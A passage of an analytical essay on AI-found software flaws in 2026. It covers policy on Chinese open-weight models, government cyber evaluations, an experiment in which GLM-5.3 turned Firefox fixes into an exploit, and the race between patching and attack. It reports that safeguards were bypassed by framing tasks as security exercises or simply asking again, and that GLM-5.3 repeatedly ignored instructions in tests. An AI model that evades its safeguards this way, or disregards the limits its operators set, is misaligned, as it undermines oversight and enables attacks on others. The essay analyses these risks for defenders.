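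Officials discussed options including sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies' dealings with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting. After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In August it completed a voluntary scheme for reviewing powerful closed models before release. The scheme explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October, Zhou (2026) still saw no blanket ban, only narrower measures such as limits on what public bodies may buy (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

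Congress has been more worried about Chinese models. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on them. Their chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen expect an AI model to be harder to remove, because people can download, alter and rename it and build it into other products. They also write that stripping out the safeguards of Z.ai's latest open model would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

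The chairmen's example of the danger is an attacker who broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The break-ins show that the misuse people feared from open models has begun, but an attacker doesn't need a new flaw to break into a bank, so we can't tell from them whether such a model could find the next Java4Shell.

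Their recommendations start with building a competitive American alternative, which would make American companies less dependent on China but wouldn't hinder attackers.

Other critics of a ban still want rules. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls banning open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce the risks like everyone else. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting developers sell or distribute a model in the United States only after it passes safety tests, including one for cybersecurity. Testing before release makes sense because the developer can still decide not to publish. But Z.ai could skip the tests, give up the American market and put its weights online anyway.

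R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability at all, or only decides who can get it easily. American law may also limit what the government can do. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech.

### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government, not the US government, can decide whether Z.ai publishes its next model. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 more technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a Chinese state-media report. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of technology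 for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

Those two items may not stop the releases that worry American officials. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Anyone could already download GLM-5.3, so the rules would apparently not apply to it. They also don't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

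Chinese developers haven't stopped releasing models. Until the final list takes effect, they have to register specified exports in advance. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licences, according to a 22 October announcement by an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Catherine Thorbecke concluded in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but wasn't doing so.

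*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) had described the same ambivalence in August. Xi Jinping had just called for both open source and "security and controllability" in one speech, and Webster thought the government hadn't decided how to balance them.

If Beijing did hold back models that are very good at finding flaws, neither foreign attackers nor foreign defenders could download the weights. Chinese companies could still sell access over the internet, but a company in Hugging Face's position would then have to choose between sending its attack logs to a Chinese company and doing without the models.

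### Weights that people have already downloaded

None of these measures would remove GLM-5.3 from a criminal's computer. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright American ban as nearly impossible to enforce for this reason. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, but New York-based Hugging Face still ran GLM-5.2. If a ban passed, a bank would probably delete its copy, while criminals would keep using theirs.

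A rule for cloud companies might have a little more effect. Most people can't run a model as big as Kimi K3 at home, so some attackers would have to rent servers. But they could rent them in another country, use stolen accounts or choose a smaller model.

The best reply from supporters of restrictions is that they want to delay the next model, not recall the last one. A downloaded model stays roughly as good as it was unless its user trains it further or gives it a better harness, while developers repair the software it might attack. If nobody published a better open model than GLM-5.3 for two years, Pleat's maintainers could fix the bugs GLM-5.3 can find and use newer hosted models to look for others, so the thief's copy would become less useful every month.

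This reply works only for measures that take effect before a developer publishes the weights. Khawam makes a similar point about export controls, which he thinks can still work at the right chokepoints. One speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion wanted to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power, on which they still rely heavily. Another possible chokepoint is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this with American models, and Zhou reports that in October Anthropic made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning for distillation. Such measures could slow the next Chinese open model, though nobody knows by how much, and defenders could keep using the open models they already have.

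## How close open-weight models are to the models that found these flaws

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that is still true, defenders have a few months to work with each new model before attackers can download something similar. But AISI based the estimate, published in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, mainly on tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and both Z.ai and OpenAI have since released much stronger models.

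### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. It is a variant of GPT-6 Astra, the company's general-purpose model from September, and is intended for authorised security work such as finding flaws and testing web applications, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026). So far only selected customers of Daybreak Red can use it. OpenAI plans to admit the rest but hasn't announced a date. Daybreak is its programme for giving defenders early access to its strongest models.

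Of the three figures OpenAI published about GPT-6 Cyber's work, only the smallest counts new discoveries. The model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla rated high severity and soon began releasing fixes for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) adds that the model showed 30 known Firefox issues to be more serious than people had thought.

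The two larger figures concern the Linux kernel. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws, confirming that each was real by triggering it on a test system. For 948 of them, or 55%, it also built a working exploit. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) describes these as local privilege escalation exploits, which give full control of a computer to someone who can already run programs on it. To use one against a web server, an attacker would first need another way in, such as the Java flaw.

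GPT-6 Cyber built 948 exploits, nearly six times the 166 that GPT-5.6 Sol built with the same software harness. Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the PHP flaw less than three months earlier. On ExploitGym, a test in which the model is told what the flaw is and must build an exploit for it, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI calls a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) points out that this rating describes the model and not the Firefox flaws.

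GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI still released Astra widely, with stronger safeguards. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber therefore doesn't keep all of this ability from the public, though people using Astra have to get past more filters to reach it.

### The July estimate

AISI measured the gap by matching each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

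Part of the study used 70 short tasks, which included finding and exploiting flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen suited a technical person with little experience of security, eight called for an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the rest were in between. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well at all levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier in February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

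AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was bad at keeping a long task going. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking at the time. The upper figure of seven months therefore applies only to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models.

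Finding a mistake in a shared library such as Pleat is more like the short tasks than the network attack, so the lower end of AISI's range is probably the better guide to who will find the next flaw. AISI also trusts the short tasks more, because it has many of them and only a few networks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. It compared the model's general abilities with GPT-5.2's, from December 2025. By these comparisons, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind at hacking.

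The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it was shrinking. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would make the same jumps.

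Comparing average scores also leaves out price. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A thief can make more attempts for the same money with a cheaper model. Suppose a leading model finds Pleat's flaw in half of its attempts, while an open model finds it in one attempt out of 50. In 50 attempts, the open model would have a 64% chance of finding the flaw at least once. At $6.12 each, those attempts would cost $306, and a program could check whether any of the resulting exploits worked. More attempts don't help, though, if the flaw is so hard to find that the model has practically no chance of success.

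### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which was developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The test measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

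Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, a month after Moonshot released Kimi K3. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4%, more than double that of GLM-5.2. The best open-weight score had risen from less than 28% to over 54% in about two months. Z.ai may not have set up the test exactly as the two government institutes did, so the score is only a rough measure of the gap to the American models. On another test, CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

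GLM-5.3 matched the best American models on some tests and was well behind them on others. It seems to have caught up sooner at recognising and reasoning about flaws than at turning them into exploits, which is harder. That makes it less likely that open models will be slow to find the next flaw, though attackers using them may take longer to exploit it.

Other testers have also found a large improvement. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. That was Irregular's best result so far for an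 openly available model, but the model failed the other ten attacks every time.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets, and in tests the model left forbidden services alone 99.93% of the time. A company that wants to test its own live systems needs a model that stays within set limits, especially after what happened to Hugging Face, though a thief may not care whether a model does.

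*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. It describes Mythos as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish, and reports that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted that such models would spread, so it has reasons to stress the resemblance. But Nathan Lambert, despite his scepticism, also puts the two models on the same level.

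If they are right, open models did make the jump that AISI was unsure about. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Axios reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, making them due at the end of the month. The gap between the two models was a little under five months, which is within AISI's range.

These comparisons all use test scores, and most of the tests use known flaws. Z.ai also tried GLM-5.3 on real software, working with two universities and several of China's leading security companies. They found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, and rated more than 1,000 of them as medium or high risk. Many had gone unnoticed for years. A thief working alone would not have so many specialists to help, but finding the Java flaw also took expert help, since Calif's researchers chose the target and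 planned the search. Skilled people can use an open-weight model to find serious, previously unknown flaws.

GLM-5.3 may no longer be the strongest open model. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and its early results suggested that the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

### The attack on Firefox

In a test environment without internet access, Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 build exploits for six releases of Firefox. They published the results at the end of October. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the releases, which run from Firefox 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each was the current version at some point between 17 September and 26 October.

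The researchers wanted to imitate an attacker with modest skills and resources. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest attempt took 12. It produced a web page that could read a file on the computer of anyone who opened the page and send it to the attacker. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the cost of about $1,000 per release excludes building the environment and running early trials. Including that work brought the Firefox total to over $100,000.

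The researchers told GLM-5.3 to look for published fixes that hadn't yet reached users, then gave it no more help. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which changes repaired a security flaw and decide which of those flaws to use. This is much easier than searching the whole browser, because the instruction implied that some of the recent changes would lead to a flaw. But it is harder than a test like ExploitGym, where the model is given the flaw to attack.

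Against the most recent Firefox releases, the attack needed both a flaw that Mozilla had already fixed in the source code and an unpublished one to get past the browser's protections. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. GLM-5.3 was working alone, so it presumably found this flaw itself. If so, a Chinese open-weight model has already found a zero-day in a browser with 200 million users and used it in a working attack.

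That second flaw was useful only in combination with the first, so it was not comparable to Java4Shell. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, far more than GLM-5.3's one. That comparison is unfair to GLM-5.3, though, because it was working to complete an attack and didn't need more flaws once it had that one.

Epoch spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome, but GLM-5.3 failed against it. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the attack might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open model.

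No safeguard blocked the experiment, even when the researchers used GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service. They had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could easily do the same. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, so AISI asked again.

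### Cheaper models with better harnesses

Bruce Schneier says a better harness can make up for a weaker model, and cites Aisle's reproduction of the Claude Mythos findings as an example. If he is right, we can infer little about the gap between attackers and defenders from the gap between models.

But Aisle reproduced flaws that Anthropic had already announced, so it knew they were there. How much this helped depends on how much code its model had to search. Pleat has 40,000 lines, which could be divided into 200 pieces of 200 lines each. A small model that is given only the piece with the flaw, and notices the mistake, has reproduced the discovery. A thief who doesn't know where the flaw is has to give the model all 200 pieces. If the model wrongly flags one harmless piece in ten, the thief gets about 20 false alarms along with the real flaw and can't tell them apart at a glance. A reproduction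 that uses only the faulty piece produces none of these false alarms.

A good harness can deal with many of those false alarms. It can use a second model to try to refute each finding, or test each one on a running copy of Pleat and discard those that have no effect. Twenty-one suspected flaws aren't many for a computer to check. So Schneier's general point about harnesses is still plausible, even though the Aisle result is weak evidence that a small model can find unknown flaws.

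Going by OpenAI's Linux figures, an attacker with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would need a harness nearly six times as productive as OpenAI's to build as many exploits as GPT-6 Cyber. That may be possible for some jobs, but OpenAI and Calif can also improve their harnesses and use better models in them.

A strong model may also need very little harness if the search is narrowed to the right place, as Chainguard's search of PHP showed. Wiz found the PHP flaws independently, which suggests that skilled teams can find such flaws with their own methods, but Wiz has expert staff and isn't limited to cheap models.

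The most worrying combination for finding the next flaw is probably a good open model, a good harness and a team that knows which software to search. The 2,436 vulnerabilities found with GLM-5.3 came from a similar combination. A harness is ordinary software that its makers can share, so less skilled attackers could eventually download one along with the model.

### OpenAI's newer models on a harder network

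While open models were catching up with Mythos, OpenAI's models were moving ahead. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network in the July study contained a chain of vulnerabilities for the models to follow. But AISI did not deliberately build a way into Zero Energy, and it reviewed the design for security, so a model had to find a route that nobody had planned.

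GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

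A real company would be harder to break into. Zero Energy had no security staff watching for intruders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. Irregular's own tests, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but couldn't successfully attack fully hardened ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the AISI result seriously and told organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

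AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so there is no direct comparison with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's results elsewhere are closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's than to GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, which is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 wouldn't either.

 

All of these results are for models with their safeguards switched off. AISI could arrange that with OpenAI, but criminals can't, so they can use GPT-6 Astra only as far as its filters allow, while they can use all of GLM-5.3's abilities. For them, the practical gap between open and closed models must therefore be smaller than the gap in ability, and GLM-5.3 may already be the more useful of the two.

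### What the gap implies for a flaw found in November

Suppose a researcher uses GPT-6 Cyber to find a flaw in Pleat on 17 November 2026, and no earlier model could have found it. AISI measures the gap from a model's release, so the count starts on 5 November, when GPT-6 Cyber was released. With a gap of four to seven months, the first open-weight model that could find the same flaw would arrive between 5 March and 5 June 2027. With the 2025 gap of six to ten months, it would arrive between 5 May and 5 September 2027.

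These dates are extrapolated from a gap measured on models from June, which may not hold for models that don't exist yet. Chinese developers could fall behind, or keep their next models private. They could also catch up faster, since the gap has been shrinking.

The starting date matters more than the size of the gap. If GPT-6 Astra could already have found Pleat's flaw, the count starts on 3 September, and an open model could find it between 3 January and 3 April 2027. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have found it, GLM-5.3 might be able to find it today. Calif reported the Java flaw before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, so an open model that could find a similar flaw may be closer than the March date suggests. The cryptographic weaknesses have no starting date to count from, because OpenAI and Anthropic found them with models they haven't released.

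If Pleat's maintainers worked as quickly as they did before, they would publish a fix on 30 December 2026, 43 days after the report and more than two months before the earliest date for an open model to match GPT-6 Cyber. A thief who waited for that model would be too late to find this flaw first, but could still use the model to look for flaws in Pleat that the researcher had missed, or in programs that nobody had searched with GPT-6 Cyber.

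## Whether fixes reach users before attackers do

After Pleat's maintainers published their fix on 30 December, the thief could still use the flaw against any copy that users had not updated. An open-weight model too weak to find the mistake in all of Pleat's code might well recognise it in the dozen lines that the fix changed. So having better AI models than attackers helps defenders only if maintainers can fix the flaws they hear about and users install the fixes in time.

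### How many flaws people found, and how many attackers used

VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and attacks on them, counts vulnerabilities by their CVE numbers. Its count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November and had reached 100,222 by that afternoon, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count, by the website CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Forecasters had expected fewer. A June forecast put the year's total at about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. By late September experts were projecting 96,000, Greig reported in *Google* (2026).

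Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching explains most of the increase. Some of it comes from VulnCheck and GitHub expanding their cataloguing and adding old records. But software makers are also fixing far more flaws than they used to. Microsoft's monthly release covered about 100 flaws on average before June. October's covered 1,415, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group, Talos.

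VulnCheck has evidence of attacks on only about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that has stayed stable. Hinton (2026) reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that attackers had used one of Microsoft's 1,415 October flaws.

However, even at a steady 1.4%, the number of flaws doubles when the total does, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. That gives security teams about 730 more flaws to deal with.

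The actual counts have risen somewhat less than that. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck first saw evidence of attacks on 884 flaws in 2025. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had listed 1,363 for the year, 54% more with almost seven weeks left. Google's much narrower count went from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, about 67% more per month. Additions to CISA's catalogue rose 37% over a year in which published flaws rose 105%.

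These totals differ because each organisation accepts different evidence of an attack, but all of them have risen. They will probably rise further, because attackers often start using a flaw months after it becomes public, and October's flaws are still recent.

### Flaws that are waiting for a fix

Anthropic searches open-source software with its Claude models and keeps a public ledger of the flaws they find. The ledger has become the main evidence for people who think flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, compared with 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%.

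Anthropic's own summary for the same date, 2 November, gives a higher figure. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws it lists, or 12%, including flaws they fixed without ever answering the report (Anthropic, 2026). The ledger's count of fixes is almost certainly too low, because VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, about twice that count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use Anthropic's Mythos model on their own products, and outsiders cannot count the flaws these companies fix without announcing them.

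Even by the better figure, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no fix yet. Anthropic had not yet reported nearly 33,000 of the models' 37,966 findings to maintainers, because outside security firms check many of them by hand first and had got through only 6,376. The firms judged 94.2% of those to be real. If roughly that share of the rest is real, Anthropic knows about tens of thousands of flaws that the software's maintainers don't. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. That is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them.

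Skipping the check would shorten that queue but leave maintainers with more reports to assess. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends findings without human review to open-source projects that ask for them. One is curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers had published 34 of the scanner's reports. They had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and were still assessing the other nine.

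Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said in an October talk that assessing one report takes hours or days, and that good reports take longer than bad ones (Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Once he has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick, so models that write repairs save him less time than one might expect. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, where more people can help. Over 90% of its reports in recent years fell below high severity, so the project now keeps secret only the few flaws that could do serious harm.

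### Shorter deadlines

On 16 November, the day before Oracle fixed the Java flaw, Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers less time. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will normally publish those of high or critical severity after 30 days and the rest after 45, instead of waiting 90 days for all of them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old deadline was based on the expectation that a flaw would stay private for months. The company no longer expects this because it increasingly sees others find the same flaws.

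Suppose 1,000 serious flaws are waiting for fixes, and each month someone else has a 2% chance of rediscovering each one. Other people would find about 59 of them if the fixes took three months, and 20 if they took one month. If some of those people are criminals, faster fixes prevent attacks.

But a deadline doesn't guarantee a fix. Under a strict 30-day rule, October's PHP flaws would have become public 41 days before the fix. Anthropic says it will agree on a different timetable when a flaw can't be fixed quickly, which will often be necessary if maintainers keep working at their present pace. It also tries to send a suggested repair with each report. It has given maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that are already past the old deadline, after which it plans to publish the reports whether or not a fix exists.

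The company is also shortening the time between a fix and the release of full technical details from 45 days to 30, so users have 15 fewer days to update before those details are public.

### The race after a fix is out

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws range from one day to almost three months, mostly because they measure different things. For every flaw with evidence of an attack, VulnCheck counts the days since its CVE number was published. The median was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had used 23% of these flaws by the time their CVE numbers were published, and about a third within 31 days.

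Recorded Future, another security company, gives an average of 24 hours, down from 72 hours the year before, according to Carrier Management (2026). That average can't describe the same group of flaws, and probably leaves out those that attackers first used months or years later. The security company CrowdStrike looked only at attacks that used a publicly available proof of concept and found that 88% began within 48 hours of its publication, according to KIberblick. That finding makes it easier to see why Calif held back its Java exploits.

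Companies have meanwhile become slower to fix critical flaws. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's annual survey of breaches, in which the median time to a fix rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. By day 43, according to VulnCheck's figures, attackers have started using between a third and a half of the flaws they will ever be seen using. A flaw is included once it has been used against anyone in the world, and most companies are not the target of that first attack.

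In February, a flaw became public in BeyondTrust, software for controlling computers remotely. An AI agent built by Hacktron AI had found it. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days and five more groups within a week. A company that took the median 43 days to update would have been exposed to all six groups for at least five weeks.

Some attackers are faster still. Hido Cohen of the security company Dream told Axios that one attacker had a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, and targeted government customers with it. Even the large hosting company in the Pleat example, which installed the fix in two days, would have been too slow against an attacker like this.

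But very fast attacks hadn't become much more common by the middle of the year. According to The Next Web, attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, apparently counting the first half of each year. This is perhaps the most reassuring number available, because attackers had many more flaws to choose from. They may be limited by their time or by the number of worthwhile targets. The figures stop in June, though, two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and a capable open model might remove such a limit.

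### The cost of hurrying

Companies test updates before installing them because an update can break something, and testing delays the fix. A new version of Java, for example, may behave slightly differently from the old one, and a bank's login system may depend on the old behavior. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, an article by Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, warns that the large number of fixes could push companies into skipping the tests.

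There are only tentative signs that this has started. On 19 November, two days after the Java fix, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* another rise in incidents that companies insisted were not cyberattacks. In some cases, he wrote, "the need to rapidly patch crashed the system". He was summarising the companies' explanations with obvious irony, and a company might rather blame an update than admit to a break-in. Hurried fixes can also be faulty, as PHP's developers found in November.

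Suppose a bank's software has 500 newly published flaws in a year, each with its own update, and one untested update in 100 causes an outage. If the bank installs all 500 updates without testing them, it will have about five outages. Attackers usually use 1.4% of published flaws, which would be only seven of these 500, and perhaps none of them against this bank. If the bank skips testing only for the updates that fix the 50 most dangerous flaws, it can expect one outage every two years. This works well if those 50 include all seven flaws that attackers use.

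Choosing the right 50 is the hard part. Under a directive that CISA issued in June, US government agencies must answer four questions about each flaw: whether people can reach the affected system from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether someone has already broken in. KIberblick recommends the same questions to everyone else. The question about existing attacks can't help the first victims, because a flaw counts as already in use only after somebody has been attacked.

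### What attackers have used AI for

An attacker can use a model to find an unknown flaw or to write an exploit for a published one. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about published flaws.

Greig reports that Google's threat researchers concluded that the rise in exploited flaws came from attackers quickly building attacks on dangerous known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The researchers also found that attackers were getting better at using AI to examine fixes. One possible reason, they said, is that comparing two versions of a program, or reading an advisory and a proof of concept, is easier to automate than searching for a new flaw. The attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 showed how well an open-weight model can do that easier job.

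Attackers do use flaws that AI found, but in the known cases, such as BeyondTrust, honest people usually found them first. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help by the middle of 2026, and had evidence of attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for all flaws. Of the 442 that it traced to Anthropic, attackers had used two. In July, a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

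The share of exploited flaws that were under attack by the day they became public fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026. If criminals had been finding many zero-days with AI, one would expect an increase. The number of such flaws may still have risen, because more flaws were exploited overall. If the share stayed at 23% until mid-November, there would have been about 320, compared with 256 in all of 2025. The measure is also rough, since it includes flaws that attackers only began to use on the day of the announcement.

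A criminal or a spy agency could still have found a zero-day with an open-weight model, as GLM-5.3 seems to have done during the Firefox experiment. It would be hard to know. Investigators who study a break-in may recover the exploit, but an exploit looks much the same whether a person or a model found the flaw it uses. Only the developers of hosted models can watch for misuse and report it, so public cases will make closed models seem more important to attackers than they are, and open models less important.

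### Whether the flaws will run out

Dontje expects the surge to end because most of the new flaws come from a limited supply of old code in widely used products. AI is finding mistakes that accumulated over decades, and once maintainers have fixed them, there should be fewer left to find. When researchers learn to look for a new kind of mistake, the number of reports typically jumps and later falls, and Dontje thinks the same could happen here. Some developers have had the same hope. In a March discussion of the growing number of reports, one suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than they wrote them. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, agreed, provided that projects examine new code just as closely before they accept it.

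The opposing argument starts from that condition. Programmers keep writing new software, and it contains new mistakes. The faulty code behind Java4Shell, for example, was less than four years old. VulnCheck also reports that attackers have started to exploit AI products, including tools for building models and software for running agents. Much of that software hardly existed a few years ago.

Researchers can use rediscovery to estimate how many flaws are left, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. Suppose a university team finds 12 serious flaws in Pleat and a company, working separately, finds 10, including six of the university's 12. If the company also found about half of all the flaws, the total is about 20. The two teams have found 16 between them, so about four are left. If only two flaws were on both lists, the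 estimated total would be 60, with 40 still to find.

So frequent rediscovery suggests that fewer flaws remain, though it also makes any one of them harder to keep secret. Anthropic says the rate is rising but gives no figure, and the duplicates in its ledger are hard to interpret. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted two in early September, and by 2 November there were about 1,670. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That is probably part of the explanation, but such a sudden jump suggests that Anthropic also started recording duplicates more thoroughly. Duplicates make up 4% of all Anthropic's findings. If only the findings that outside firms reviewed have been checked for duplicates, the share is closer to a quarter, which would imply far fewer remaining flaws.

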